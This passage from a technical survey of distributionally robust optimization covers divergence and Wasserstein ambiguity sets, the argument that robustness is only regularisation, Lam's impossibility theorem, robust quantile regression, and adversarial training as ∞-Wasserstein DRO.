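Several extensions relax the assumptions on the data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Markovian Data* (2021) applies the analysis to samples from a Markov chain, replacing KL with a conditional version of relative entropy. Van Parys's *Efficient data-driven optimization with noisy data* (2024) handles measurement noise. If the noise has a known distribution, the natural set contains every Q whose noisy version is within r of the observed data. For example, if the true rate of "yes" labels is q and an instrument flips 10 per cent of all labels, the observed rate is 0.1 + 0.8q, so the uncertainty about q is 1.25 times the uncertainty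 about the observed rate.

Protecting against corruption of an unknown kind requires a larger divergence set. If up to 1 per cent of the samples may be arbitrarily corrupted, the set must allow the adversary to replace that share of the data before the KL limit applies, and this allowance does not shrink as n grows.

For continuous data, the KL divergence between the empirical distribution and P is infinite. One remedy is to let mass move a short distance before computing the divergence. Lam and co-authors explored this in a 2023 preprint on smoothed divergences, and *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (2026) also uses sets that combine transport and divergence.

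### Bounds without the size of the model class

With a set large enough to contain P, one can again dispense with the size of the model class. Zeng and Lam (2021), in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, build a bound on excess risk this way. Let f̂ be the trained model and f* the model with the lowest true risk. The comparison of robust risks that limited the excess risk for Wasserstein balls works for any set that contains P, and gives

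excess risk of f̂ ≤ robust risk of f* − true risk of f*.

The right side involves only one model, f*, and depends on how well the ambiguity set suits the loss of f*. The number and irregularity of the other candidates do not affect it.

The drawback is that the radius must now be large enough to cover a whole distribution. If the data can take k values, the chi-square quantile with k − 1 degrees of freedom is close to k for large k, and the excess risk is at most of order √(k Var(f*)/n). For ten-dimensional data, dividing each axis into just two parts gives 1,024 cells. With n = 10,000 and a variance of 0.16, the robust margin is then about 0.13, excluding the variation of the loss within each cell. Dividing each axis into ten parts gives 10¹⁰ cells, nearly all of them empty.

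Finer cells reduce the variation within a cell but increase the statistical error. If the loss of f* has bounded slope, the best compromise in d dimensions gives a rate of n^(−1/(d+2)). For d above 2, a Wasserstein ball does slightly better, giving the coverage rate n^(−1/d) multiplied by the slope of the loss of f*.

A kernel distance avoids the slow rate. It is the largest difference between two distributions' expectations of any function whose norm in a chosen function space is at most 1. For a bounded kernel, the empirical distribution approaches P at the rate 1/√n in any dimension, so the excess risk is at most of order 1/√n times the norm of the loss of f*. But this bound is useful only if that norm is finite, which in the Sobolev spaces that common kernels generate requires the loss to have more than d/2 derivatives. In ten dimensions, this rules out any loss with a kink.

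The advantage over ERM is also limited. With k outcomes and losses between 0 and M, ERM has an excess risk of order M√(k/n) for any class, because the frequencies of the k outcomes determine the average loss of every model. With losses of slope at most L, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality gives ERM a rate of L n^(−1/d). The robust bounds depend on k, n and d in the same way, but replace M with the standard deviation of the loss of f*, and L with the slope of that loss. This is a large gain only if the class contains models whose losses vary much more than that of f*.

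## The view that distributional robustness is only regularisation

Long before DRO, statisticians dealt with overfitting by regularisation, which means adding a penalty to the average loss, usually one that grows with the size of the model's parameters. Sceptics of DRO point out that the robust risk is often also an average loss plus a penalty. For divergence sets the penalty is proportional to the standard deviation of the loss, and for Wasserstein balls it depends on how steeply the loss rises when the data change. On this view, DRO works on unseen data for the same reason that other penalties do, and a user could drop the ambiguity set and tune the weight of the penalty directly.

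### The Lipschitz penalty

The case is strongest for the 1-Wasserstein distance. Take a ball of radius r, in units of distance, around the samples z₁, …, z_n. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the loss f, meaning the steepest average slope between any two points. After subtracting the average loss from both sides, the dual formula for the robust risk becomes

robust risk − average loss = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λr + (1/n) Σ sup over z of [ f(z) − f(z_i) − λ‖z − z_i‖ ] }.

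If λ is at least L, no move pays for itself, so every bracket is zero at best and the expression equals λr. Its lowest value in this range is Lr. If λ is smaller than L and f is convex on the whole space, there is a direction in which the slope of f eventually exceeds λ and never falls back. The adversary's net gain then grows without limit, and the expression is infinite. The minimum is therefore at λ = L, and

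robust risk = average loss + rL.

The adversary approaches this value by moving a tiny share η of the mass a distance r/η in the steepest direction. The average distance moved is always r, and the gain tends to rL as η shrinks.

Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, proved the same identity for linear models without assuming convexity. They assume instead that the slope of the loss approaches its maximum as the model's output goes to infinity. (Their stated condition requires this at both plus and minus infinity, which excludes the hinge loss they use as an example, but their proof needs it at only one.) For a linear classifier with correct labels, the penalty is r times L times the dual norm of the weight vector β. The dual norm depends on how distance between inputs is measured. If β = (3, 4), L = 1 and r = 0.1, Euclidean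 distance gives a penalty of 0.5. Measuring distance by the largest change in any one coordinate gives the penalty that statisticians use to obtain sparse models, which here is 0.1 · (3 + 4) = 0.7. In both cases the robust and penalised objectives are equal at every β, so no experiment could distinguish the two methods.

The identity fails if the adversary can't move mass far enough. Suppose the data must lie between 0 and 1, the loss is max(0, z − 0.9), and all samples are at 0. The Lipschitz constant is 1, but the adversary's best move is to take mass to 1, which raises its loss by only 0.1. The robust risk is then 0.1r, a tenth of what the formula gives. The identity can also fail for bounded losses, because rL grows without limit as r increases, while the robust risk can't exceed the largest loss. In these cases, the average loss plus rL is still an upper bound on the robust risk. Chu,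 Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, derive lower and upper bounds on the robust risk from a weaker Lipschitz property, and give sufficient conditions for it to equal the penalised objective.

Gao and colleagues also note that the identity fails when labels are uncertain. Suppose the adversary may flip a label, and each flip counts as κ units of distance. With the logistic loss, flipping the label of a correctly classified sample raises its loss by exactly the sample's score, y·βᵀx. Moving the input raises the loss by at most the dual norm of β per unit of distance. Flipping therefore raises the loss more per unit of distance than moving the input does for every correctly classified sample further than κ from the decision boundary. The robust risk depends on how many such samples there are, and a fixed multiple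 of the norm can't reproduce that dependence.

### Gradient penalties

The 1-Wasserstein distance belongs to a family. The p-Wasserstein distance is the p-th root of the least average p-th power of the distance that mass must travel, and for p = ∞ it is the furthest that any mass must travel. For p greater than 1, long moves become expensive, and the adversary prefers many short ones. If sample i moves a short distance t_i in the steepest direction, its loss rises by about g_i t_i, where g_i is the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the data at that sample. The adversary maximises the average of g_i t_i subject to the constraint that the average of t_i^p is at most r^p. By Hölder's inequality, the result is

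robust risk ≈ average loss + r · ( (1/n) Σ g_i^q )^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The penalty is r times the root mean square of the gradients for p = 2, and r times their average for p = ∞. For a sample of two points with gradients 0 and 2, the penalties are 1.41r and r. As p approaches 1, the penalty approaches r times the largest gradient in the sample.

Gao and colleagues bound the error of this approximation. If the gradient changes by at most H per unit of distance and p is at least 2, the error is at most Hr². At a radius of order 1/√n, which the statistical theory supports for many problems, the penalty is of order 1/√n and the error only of order 1/n. For smooth losses and large samples, distributional robustness is therefore, to a good approximation, only regularisation.

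When the radius stays fixed, the approximation can be poor. For the loss z² with p = 2 and a single sample at 1, the formula gives 1.2 at r = 0.1, close to the exact value of 1.21, but at r = 1 it gives 3 instead of 4. If the sample is at 0, the gradient is zero, so the penalty vanishes at every radius, while the robust risk is r². A flexible model can have a loss that is flat at all the training samples and steep in between, and a penalty on the gradients at the samples would then be zero despite the steepness.

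### Lam's impossibility theorem

So far the sceptic has shown only that DRO and penalties are often the same thing. In *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, Lam proves that neither can improve on ERM in large samples. He considers any method with a tuning parameter λ that reduces to ERM at λ = 0. This λ is the weight of a norm penalty, the radius of a 1-Wasserstein ball, or the square root of the radius of a divergence set.

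Let θ₀ be the parameter with the lowest true risk and H the matrix of second derivatives of the risk there. The main assumption is that the trained parameter equals θ₀, plus an average of n independent errors with mean zero, plus λK, plus smaller terms. The vector K gives the direction in which the penalty pulls the solution. By the central limit theorem, the average of the errors behaves like Y/√n, where Y is a normal random vector with mean zero. Because the risk is flat at θ₀, the excess risk is quadratic in the distance from θ₀. If λ = a/√n, then

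n × excess risk ≈ ½ YᵀHY + ½ a² KᵀHK + a KᵀHY.

The first term is the result for ERM. The second is a nonnegative constant. The third can have either sign, but its mean is zero whatever the value of the first term, because Y and −Y are equally likely. Robustness therefore adds a constant and some noise to ERM's excess risk. If λ shrinks faster than 1/√n, both additions vanish and the method behaves like ERM. If λ shrinks more slowly, the constant dominates and the method does worse than ERM by a growing factor.

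Economists call this relation between two random losses second-order stochastic dominance. A loss A is preferable to a loss B in this sense if E[u(A)] ≤ E[u(B)] for every increasing convex function u. Anyone who dislikes both loss and uncertainty about loss would then choose A. Equivalently, B has the same distribution as A plus a non-negative amount plus noise with conditional mean zero, which is the form of the three terms above. (For losses, Lam calls the preferable variable the dominated one.) In the normal limit, Anderson's lemma gives the stronger result that, for any threshold, ERM's excess risk is at least as likely as the robust method's to stay below it.

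The theorem compares distributions of excess risk over possible datasets, so the robust method can still have lower excess risk than ERM on a particular dataset. For example, n times the excess risk in a one-parameter problem might be Y² for ERM and (Y + 1)² for the robust method, where Y is standard normal. The robust method then does better whenever Y is below −½, which happens in 31 per cent of samples.

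### Where the theorem's conditions hold

Ridge regression, which penalises the squared length of the parameter vector, seems to contradict the theorem, because a suitable penalty weight always lowers its expected squared error. A simple problem shows how the two results fit together. Let the data have d uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1 and an unknown mean μ, and let the loss be squared distance. ERM returns the sample mean, with an expected excess risk of d/n. The ridge solution shrinks the sample mean towards zero. With the best possible penalty weight, its expected excess risk is

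(d/n) · ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + d/n).

For d = 1, ‖μ‖ = 1 and n = 100, ridge regression lowers the expected excess risk from 0.01 under ERM to 0.0099. This gain hardly matters, and because it is of order 1/n², it is too small to appear in Lam's limit. Lam argues that additional variability of order n^(−3/2) outweighs it, but in this example the standard deviation of the excess risk also falls by about 1 per cent.

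The same formula also shows how much Lam's theorem depends on a fixed dimension. With d = 100, ‖μ‖ = 1 and still 100 samples, the expected excess risk falls from 1 to 0.5. Lam's paper holds the number of parameters fixed while n grows, and he acknowledges that penalties, and the Wasserstein balls equivalent to them, can help in high-dimensional problems with sparse solutions. The theorem does not cover a network with more parameters than samples. Such a network usually has many parameter vectors with the same lowest risk, so there is no single θ₀ for training to approach.

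KᵀHK must also be nonzero. Otherwise, the penalty has no first-order effect on the excess risk, and the comparison is inconclusive. This happens in the ridge example when μ = 0, since the penalty is then lowest at the true parameter and heavy shrinkage can only help. Even with μ = 0.1, d = 1 and n = 100, where the theorem formally applies, the best ridge penalty halves the expected excess risk. The limit is unreliable when the distance between the true parameter and the value that minimises the penalty is about as small as the sampling error.

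Smoothness is also essential. Duchi and Namkoong's median problem is not smooth, and the robust method learns faster than ERM on it. Lam cites this kind of problem as an exception. The penalties can also have kinks. For example, the Lipschitz penalty for a linear model is not differentiable at β = 0.

The remaining conditions are that λ tends to zero and that future data come from P. With a fixed radius, the robust solution generally doesn't converge to θ₀, so its excess risk under P doesn't vanish. Someone who fixes the radius because they expect P to change has accepted that excess risk in return for protection, and the theorem doesn't show whether the protection is worth it.

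### Trading the mean for the variance

Gotoh, Kim and Lim viewed DRO more favourably in two papers of 2018 and 2021, which Lam discusses. In their version, the adversary may choose any reweighting of the samples but incurs a penalty of 1/λ for each unit of divergence. For small λ, the average training loss of the robust solution exceeds ERM's by an amount of order λ², while the variance of the loss falls by an amount of order λ. This happens because the average loss is flat at ERM's solution and the variance usually is not, so a small step away from that solution barely raises the average loss but noticeably reduces the variance. If λ is 0.01, the average loss increases by an amount of order 0.0001 and the variance falls by an amount of order 0.01.

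Lam replies that the variance between cases rarely matters to a user who applies the model many times. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.4, its average over 10,000 cases has a standard deviation of 0.004. He adds that a user who dislikes variable losses should build that dislike into the loss function from the start. This reply is fair for a classifier that handles thousands of similar cases, but weaker for a one-off decision, such as the size of a single large order, where the variance of the loss is the risk the decision-maker faces. Both results can be true, because one concerns how the loss varies between cases and the other concerns how the expected loss varies between training sets.

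### Classification error under divergence sets

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, make a case against divergence sets that does not rely on large samples or a shrinking radius. They consider classification with the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Because all errors have the same loss, the adversary has no reason to prefer one to another, and spreading the additional weight evenly among them uses the least divergence. The worst-case error rate therefore depends only on the ordinary error rate e. For a chi-square set with a radius of 0.5, it is

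e + √(0.5 · e(1 − e)),

as long as this is below 1.

Suppose one classifier errs on 10 per cent of the samples and another on 20 per cent. Their worst-case error rates are 0.1 + √0.045, or about 31 per cent, and 0.2 + √0.08, or about 48 per cent. With a KL set of the same nominal radius, the figures are about 50 and 66 per cent. Hu and colleagues prove that, for any φ-divergence and any radius, the classifier with fewer errors has the lower worst-case error rate, except that classifiers tie once their worst-case rates reach 100 per cent. DRO and ERM therefore rank classifiers in the same way.

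In practice, training uses a smooth surrogate such as the logistic loss. The robust solution then generally differs from ERM's, but Hu and colleagues show that, for models with a single real-valued output, it is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss. With a KL set, the adversary weights each sample in proportion to exp(loss/γ), where γ depends on the radius. When γ = 1, multiplying the slope of the logistic loss by this weight gives the slope of the exponential loss, which the boosting algorithm AdaBoost minimises. For a badly misclassified sample with a score of −5, the slope rises from about 1 to 148. If that sample is mislabelled, the robust classifier shifts towards fitting the wrong label.

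Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained linear models on eight small classification datasets, and the average test error was higher with a KL set than with ERM on all eight, although the difference was sometimes tiny. On satellite images the error was 30.8 per cent with the KL set and 25.2 per cent with ERM, and on census data it was 15.4 and 15.3 per cent. By their theorem, a higher ordinary error rate also means a higher worst-case one.

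The argument depends on the adversary's freedom to reweight every sample separately. Hu and colleagues suggest letting the adversary change only the proportions of known groups, leaving the data within each group unchanged. Suppose there are two groups, and the classifier with a 10 per cent error rate makes all its errors in the smaller one, which contains a fifth of the data. Its error rate in that group is then 50 per cent. The other classifier has a 20 per cent error rate in both groups. With a chi-square radius of 0.5, the adversary can increase the smaller group's share from 20 to about 48 per cent. This raises the first classifier's worst-case error rate to 24 per cent, while the second's stays at 20 per cent, so DRO now selects the second classifier even though ERM selects the first.

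In the experiments, the restricted method worked roughly as intended. On a letter-recognition task where the class proportions could change, it reduced the worst-case error rate from 36.6 to 22.5 per cent but raised the ordinary error rate from 14.3 to 19.3 per cent. On the satellite images, it did not improve the worst-case error rate.

The theorem also doesn't extend to Wasserstein balls. A transport adversary can push correctly classified inputs across the decision boundary, so the worst-case error rate depends on how many inputs lie near the boundary as well as on how many are already misclassified.

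### Bounding the risk and lowering it

Defenders of DRO can accept Lam's theorem and reply that low excess risk is not the only aim. Van Parys and colleagues, for instance, aimed to limit out-of-sample disappointment, which is common under ERM because the average training loss tends to understate the risk. Lam agrees that the aims differ and that a reliable upper bound on the risk is useful when the stakes are high.

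This defence supports using the robust risk more than robust training. The exact bounds for Wasserstein balls hold simultaneously for every model in the class, including the one that ERM selects, so a user could train by ERM and report the resulting model's robust risk as the bound. Robust training gives the lowest such bound, but the improvement is small in a smooth problem with few parameters. With a penalty weight of order 1/√n, the two bounds differ by order 1/n, while both include a margin of order 1/√n.

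A better argument for the ambiguity set is that it gives the penalty a meaning. Someone who selects a penalty weight of 0.1 for a linear classifier by cross-validation normally learns only that 0.1 worked best. Under the Wasserstein identity, the training objective also bounds the average loss for every shift that moves the samples by an average distance of up to 0.1. The identity also links the choice of norm to a judgement about which changes in the inputs are likely. Gao and colleagues draw the same lesson from their own equivalence and propose the gradient penalty as a principled way to regularise models that have no standard penalty. In the method of Hu and colleagues, the groups give the penalty its meaning. For small radii, the method is equivalent to penalising the standard deviation of the error rate between groups, a penalty few people would have chosen without first specifying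 the shift they wanted to guard against.

The sceptic can still object that the stated set of shifts is not always plausible. For a 1-Wasserstein ball around 100 samples, the worst case may move a single sample by 100 times the radius and leave the other 99 in place. The penalty then protects against a kind of shift few users have in mind.

### Quantile regression: equal objectives, different risks

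*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, by Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), contains a counterexample to the idea that a robust method and its equivalent penalty must perform alike. Quantile regression predicts a value that the outcome should stay below with a chosen probability α. Its loss is α times the error when the prediction is too low and 1 − α times the error when it is too high. With α = 0.9, the loss is nine times as large for a prediction that is too low as for one that is too high by the same amount.

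The mechanism is easiest to see for p = ∞, where the adversary may move every sample by up to r. For a linear model, this changes each residual, the outcome minus the prediction, by up to rB, where B is the dual norm of the slope coefficients together with a −1 for the outcome. The worst loss for a residual u is the larger of α(u + rB) and (1 − α)(rB − u). A short calculation shows that this equals

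the ordinary loss at u + (2α − 1)rB, plus 2α(1 − α)rB.

The first part is the ordinary loss with all residuals shifted by the same amount, and the second is a penalty on the slopes. The model can cancel the shift by raising its intercept by (2α − 1)rB, so after minimising over the intercept, the robust objective is exactly the average loss plus the penalty. The robust and the penalised regression have the same optimal training value and the same slopes, but different intercepts. For α = 0.9, the robust intercept is higher by 0.8rB.

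Zhang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for every p above 1. The intercepts coincide if α = ½ or p = 1. They also show that, for p above 1, the quantile loss is the only convex loss, up to scaling and shifts, for which minimising over an intercept turns the worst case into the ordinary value plus a constant times the radius, for every starting distribution and radius.

Whether the higher intercept helps depends on the penalised model's coverage, the probability that a new outcome falls below its prediction. For α above ½, raising the intercept slightly lowers the true risk if the coverage is below α and increases it otherwise. Quantile regression tends to have too little coverage when the sample is small relative to the number of inputs, so the correction then goes in the right direction. In large samples the coverage approaches α and the correction increases the true risk, but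 only by an amount of order 1/n when r is of order 1/√n, which is consistent with Lam's theorem.

Zhang and colleagues simulated a linear model with 30 inputs and normal noise with a standard deviation of 5. With α = 0.9, p = 2 and r = 1/√n, the average intercepts were:

| Samples | Robust | Penalised | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.64 | 3.62 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.21 | 4.44 | 3.20 |
| 100 | 7.63 | 5.40 | 5.11 |
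| 200 | 7.73 | 6.12 | 6.00 |

At 200 samples, the penalised intercept is closer than the robust one to 6.41, the 0.9-quantile of the noise, but this doesn't show that it is more accurate. The best intercept would be 6.41 only if the slopes were exactly right. Errors in the slopes make the residuals on new data more variable than the noise, so the best intercept is higher. If the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the usual large-sample formula for an unpenalised fit puts it at about 7.7 for 200 samples, very close to the robust value.

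On test data, the robust method had a lower loss than the penalised one at 50 and 100 samples, both at the best radius for each method and over most of the range of radii. The gap was narrower at 200 samples. The data were all simulated, and the penalised regression kept the intercept from its own fit. A fairer comparison would correct that intercept on held-out data, which requires an extra step but no ambiguity set.

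The guarantees proved for the two methods' common training value also differ. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with a radius of order 1/√n up to a logarithmic factor, this value is with high probability an upper bound on the robust model's true risk. For the penalised model, they prove the bound only with an extra term proportional to the penalty weight. The radius their theorem requires is much too large for practical use, since the constant in front of 1/√n exceeds 18,000 for 30 inputs and α = 0.9.

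## The view that adversarial training is distributional robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. The standard defence is adversarial training. At each step, it moves every input in the batch to the worst point it can find within a distance ε, then adjusts the model to lower its loss there. The aim is to minimise the adversarial risk, which is the expected loss after an adversary has moved every input to the worst point within ε.

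The adversarial risk is exactly a robust risk whose ambiguity set is a ball of radius ε in the ∞-Wasserstein distance. This distance is the smallest r for which mass can move from one distribution to the other without any of it travelling further than r. Only the inputs may move, not the labels. On this view, adversarial training is Wasserstein DRO with p = ∞.

### The identity and its proof

Fix a model and write f(x, y) for its loss on input x with label y. Let f_ε(x, y) be the supremum of f(x′, y) over all x′ within ε of x, so that the adversarial risk is E_P[f_ε]. The identity is

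sup { E_Q[f] : Q within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of P, labels fixed } = E_P[f_ε].

To show that the left side is at least as large as the right, we fix any η > 0 and move each input's mass to a point within ε of it where the loss is within η of the supremum. No mass moves further than ε, so the new distribution lies in the ball, and its expected loss is at least E_P[f_ε] − η. The inequality follows because η can be arbitrarily small.

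For the other direction, let Q be any distribution in the ball. We can pair the mass of P with the mass of Q so that the points in each pair, x from P and x′ from Q, share a label y and lie at most ε apart. The supremum defining f_ε(x, y) includes x′, so f(x′, y) ≤ f_ε(x, y). Averaging over all pairs gives E_Q[f] ≤ E_P[f_ε].

Suppose a classifier gets 5 per cent of the data wrong, and another 12 per cent is classified correctly but lies close enough to the decision boundary for an adversary to move it across. The adversarial error rate is then 17 per cent, and the worst distribution in the ball is the one in which that 12 per cent has been moved across.

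The proof is short because the ∞-Wasserstein constraint applies to each input separately. An adversary who controls the whole distribution can therefore do no more damage than one who attacks the inputs one at a time. For finite p, the adversary could perturb one input less in order to perturb another more. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit the identity to Gao and colleagues, who proved it in 2017 for discrete distributions and later for general ones.

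### Measurability and attainment

Both steps of the proof rely on unstated measurability conditions. The function f_ε is a supremum over uncountably many points, so it might not be measurable, and E_P[f_ε] might then be undefined. It exceeds a level t at exactly those x that have a neighbour x′ with f(x′, y) > t. This set is a projection of a set of pairs (x, x′), and the projection of a Borel set need not be Borel. The choice of a near-worst neighbour must also be measurable, or moving the mass would not produce a distribution. Neither condition matters for a training set of n points, which requires only n choices.

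Kuhn and colleagues assume that the data lie in a compact set and that the loss is upper semicontinuous, meaning that its value at a point is never below the limit of its values nearby. Every point then has a worst neighbour, which can be chosen measurably, and moving each point to its worst neighbour produces a distribution that attains the supremum. The 0–1 loss is upper semicontinuous only if points on the decision boundary count as errors for both classes.

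*A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) gives the most general version. It allows any measurable loss whose expectation under P is above minus infinity, on any complete and separable metric space, as long as the transport cost is continuous and finite. The usual way to fix labels is to give label changes infinite transport cost, which violates this condition. With finitely many labels, a transport cost of 2ε for a label change forbids the same moves within a ball of radius ε and keeps the cost continuous.

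Continuity matters in the second step because that step assumed a pairing with no distance above ε, while the definition of the ball only guarantees pairings with distances up to ε + δ for every δ > 0. Zhang, Yang and Gao construct a discontinuous cost on the unit square for which the identity fails. One can move the uniform distribution on the left edge to the right edge at a maximum cost arbitrarily close to 101, but not at 101 itself. The shifted distribution therefore belongs to the ball of radius 101, although no point on the right edge is within 101 of any point on the left. For a loss that is 1 on the right edge and 0 elsewhere, the robust risk is 1 and the adversarial risk is 0. If both sides use strict inequalities, the identity needs only measurability.

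### Bounding clean risk from perturbed training data

In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) apply the identity to a different threat. An attacker moves the training inputs by up to ε, leaving the labels correct, so that a model trained on them fails on clean data. Write D for the clean distribution and D̂ for the perturbed one. Distance is symmetric, so D lies in the ball of radius ε around D̂. The coverage argument for Wasserstein balls then gives, for every classifier,

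risk under D ≤ robust risk around D̂ = adversarial risk under D̂.

A defender who trains adversarially on the perturbed data is therefore minimising an upper bound on the clean risk.

The limit on the attacker's budget guarantees coverage here, whereas coverage is much harder to achieve against sampling error. But when applied to n perturbed samples, the bound only limits the average loss on the n clean samples they came from. Extending it to unseen data still requires a statistical argument, which Tao and colleagues avoid by stating their theorem for distributions.

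The bound fails if the defender's budget is smaller than the attacker's and becomes loose if it is much larger. Even with equal budgets, the bound can be as high as the adversarial risk on clean data with budget 2ε, because every point within ε of a perturbed input is within 2ε of the clean one. The defence works well only if some classifier is robust at twice the attacker's budget.

Tao and colleagues illustrate this with two Gaussian classes. One strong feature has mean 1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative, and d weak features have means of ±η. The attacker may shift each feature by 2η. With η = 0.01, noise of standard deviation 1 and d = 10,000, the best classifier trained on clean data is 92.1 per cent accurate. If the attacker reverses the weak features, the best classifier for the perturbed data is only 50 per cent accurate on clean data. The best linear classifier under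 adversarial training ignores the weak features and reaches 84.1 per cent. If the attacker instead exaggerates the weak features to 3η, standard training reaches 89.7 per cent and adversarial training reaches 92.1 per cent, almost exactly the clean optimum.

### Attacks that fall short of the worst case

Real attacks only approximate the worst point. The fast gradient sign method changes every coordinate by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, which is optimal for a linear model when distance is the largest change in any coordinate. An iterated version takes smaller steps of size τ and returns to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. In *Adversarial flows*, Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024) prove that as τ shrinks to zero, the iterates converge, at least along a subsequence, to a curve that raises the loss as fast as possible at a speed of at most 1. They also use curves of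 this kind in a space of distributions to describe the attack on a whole distribution.

Such a curve can stop at a local maximum. The attacked data then form a distribution in the ball, but its expected loss may be well below the worst case. Adversarial training in practice therefore minimises a lower bound on the robust risk, and a low value does not certify robustness. There is also a gap between training and test data, because the attacks act on training inputs. This gap motivated *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, a 2017 workshop paper by Staib and Jegelka. They found it unclear how to reason about perturbations of unseen test data when the adversary acts on the training set, and proposed Wasserstein DRO as a theoretical tool.

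### The penalised method of Sinha and colleagues

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, addressed both gaps by giving up the fixed budget. Their adversary pays λ per unit of transport cost, as in the dual formula for the robust risk, but the user chooses λ in advance and the radius follows from it. With half the squared distance as the cost, training minimises the average of

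φ_λ(x, y) = max over x′ of { f(x′, y) − (λ/2)‖x′ − x‖² }.

A hard budget has the same form, with a cost of zero up to ε and infinity beyond.

The quadratic penalty makes the inner problem tractable when the loss is smooth. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most L per unit of distance, the curvature of the loss is at most L in any direction. The penalty subtracts λ from the curvature everywhere, so for λ > L the adversary's objective curves downwards in every direction. It is therefore strongly concave, with a single peak that gradient ascent finds quickly from any starting point. Training then proceeds much like ordinary adversarial training. Each iteration draws a sample, moves it uphill for a few steps, and updates the model at the new point. Sinha and colleagues prove that, for λ > L, this procedure converges to a stationary point at the usual rate for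 stochastic gradient methods, up to an error from stopping the inner ascent early.

Concavity limits how much robustness the method can guarantee. At the peak, the slope of the loss equals λ times the distance moved. If the slope never exceeds G, no input moves further than G/λ, which is less than G/L because concavity requires λ to exceed L. A model whose loss bends sharply has a large L, so the guarantee covers only tiny perturbations.

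For any λ, the penalised loss also gives an upper bound on the adversarial loss, because every x′ within ε of x satisfies

f(x′, y) ≤ φ_λ(x, y) + λε²/2.

Let the loss at input x be 1 + sin x, which has G = L = 1, and take a sample at 0 with λ = 2. The adversary moves the sample to 0.45, and φ_λ is about 1.232. For ε = 0.45 the bound is 1.435, which equals the worst loss within that distance. For ε = 0.2 the bound is 1.27 and the worst loss is 1.20, and for ε = 1 they are 2.23 and 1.84. The bound is tight at the distance the adversary moved the sample and looser at shorter and longer distances.

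Sinha and colleagues extend this to unseen data. With high probability, the robust risk in a ball of radius ρ around P is at most λρ plus the average of φ_λ over the training samples, plus an error term of order 1/√n. This holds simultaneously for all models in the class and all ρ, measured in units of transport cost. A ball with ρ = ε²/2 contains every distribution that an ε-bounded adversary can reach, so the bound also covers the adversarial risk on new data. It is not exact in Le and Malick's sense, because the error term is added separately instead of being absorbed into the radius. The error term also grows with the size of the model class, and Sinha and colleagues concede that it may be too large for security-critical use. They suggest computing the bound on a test set instead, where it certifies the adversarial loss on those particular samples.

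The certificate is valid only if the ascent finds the global maximum. Networks with ReLU activations have no finite L, and finding the worst perturbation for them is NP-hard, so Sinha and colleagues used smooth activations. For a small network trained on the MNIST digits, they checked the curvature at the training points and found the objective concave for 98 per cent of them. The other 2 per cent have no guarantee, and checking only the training points cannot rule out higher curvature nearby. In those experiments, the method matched or beat other forms of adversarial training against imperceptible attacks but did worse against large ones, which require a small λ that makes the method a heuristic like the others.

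### A game between classifier and adversary

The results so far apply to one model at a time, whether a threshold or a deep network. Further results concern how low the adversarial risk can go when the learner may choose any measurable classifier.

Suppose half the data belong to class 0 and are uniform between 0 and 1, and half belong to class 1 and are uniform between 1 and 2. Let ε = 0.1. A threshold at 1 has an adversarial error rate of 10 per cent, because the adversary can push every class 0 input above 0.9 and every class 1 input below 1.1 across it. No classifier can do better, even if the adversary has to commit first. Suppose it shifts class 0 right by 0.1 and class 1 left by 0.1. The two classes then have equal density between 0.9 and 1.1, where a fifth of the data now lie, and any classifier gets half of those inputs wrong.

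In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022), Pydi and Jog prove that, for any two classes in ordinary d-dimensional space, the lowest adversarial risk equals the Bayes error (the lowest error any classifier can achieve) for the hardest pair of class distributions that the adversary can produce within the two ∞-Wasserstein balls. Adversarial risk can therefore be treated as a game between the classifier and an adversary who chooses the pair of distributions. The order in which they move makes no difference, and the game has a saddle point, which is a classifier and an attack that are each optimal against the other.

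An attack and a classifier form a saddle point if the attack moves each class so as to cause the most errors for the classifier, and the classifier is optimal for the attacked data. The two shifts and the threshold at 1 satisfy both conditions. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) derives conditions of this type from the minimax theorem.

The 10 per cent figure depends on keeping labels fixed. If an input of class 0 moves from 0.95 to 1.05, it lands where only class 1 naturally occurs, but the definition still counts the answer "class 1" as an error. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) contrasts this with a definition that compares the prediction with the true label at the new location. Under that definition, the threshold at 1 has an adversarial risk of zero. Which definition to use depends on the application. If ε is small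 enough that no real input changes its class within that distance, the two definitions agree on the correct answer.

### Optimal-transport formulas

The adversary's side of the game is an optimal partial transport problem. To make two inputs of different classes indistinguishable, the adversary must move them to the same point, which it can do by moving each halfway if they are at most 2ε apart. The lowest adversarial risk is therefore the largest amount of class 0 mass that can be paired with an equal amount of class 1 mass at distances of at most 2ε. The transport is partial because some of the mass may stay unpaired. In the example, class 0 inputs between 0.8 and 1 pair with class 1 inputs between 1 and 1.2, which again gives a risk of 0.1.

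Pydi and Jog prove that a saddle point exists in ordinary space and in any complete and separable metric space where any two points have a midpoint. The midpoint lets the adversary bring together two inputs that are 2ε apart by moving each one halfway. If the only possible inputs are whole numbers and ε = ½, the inputs 0 and 1 are 2ε apart but have no midpoint, so the adversary cannot bring them together.

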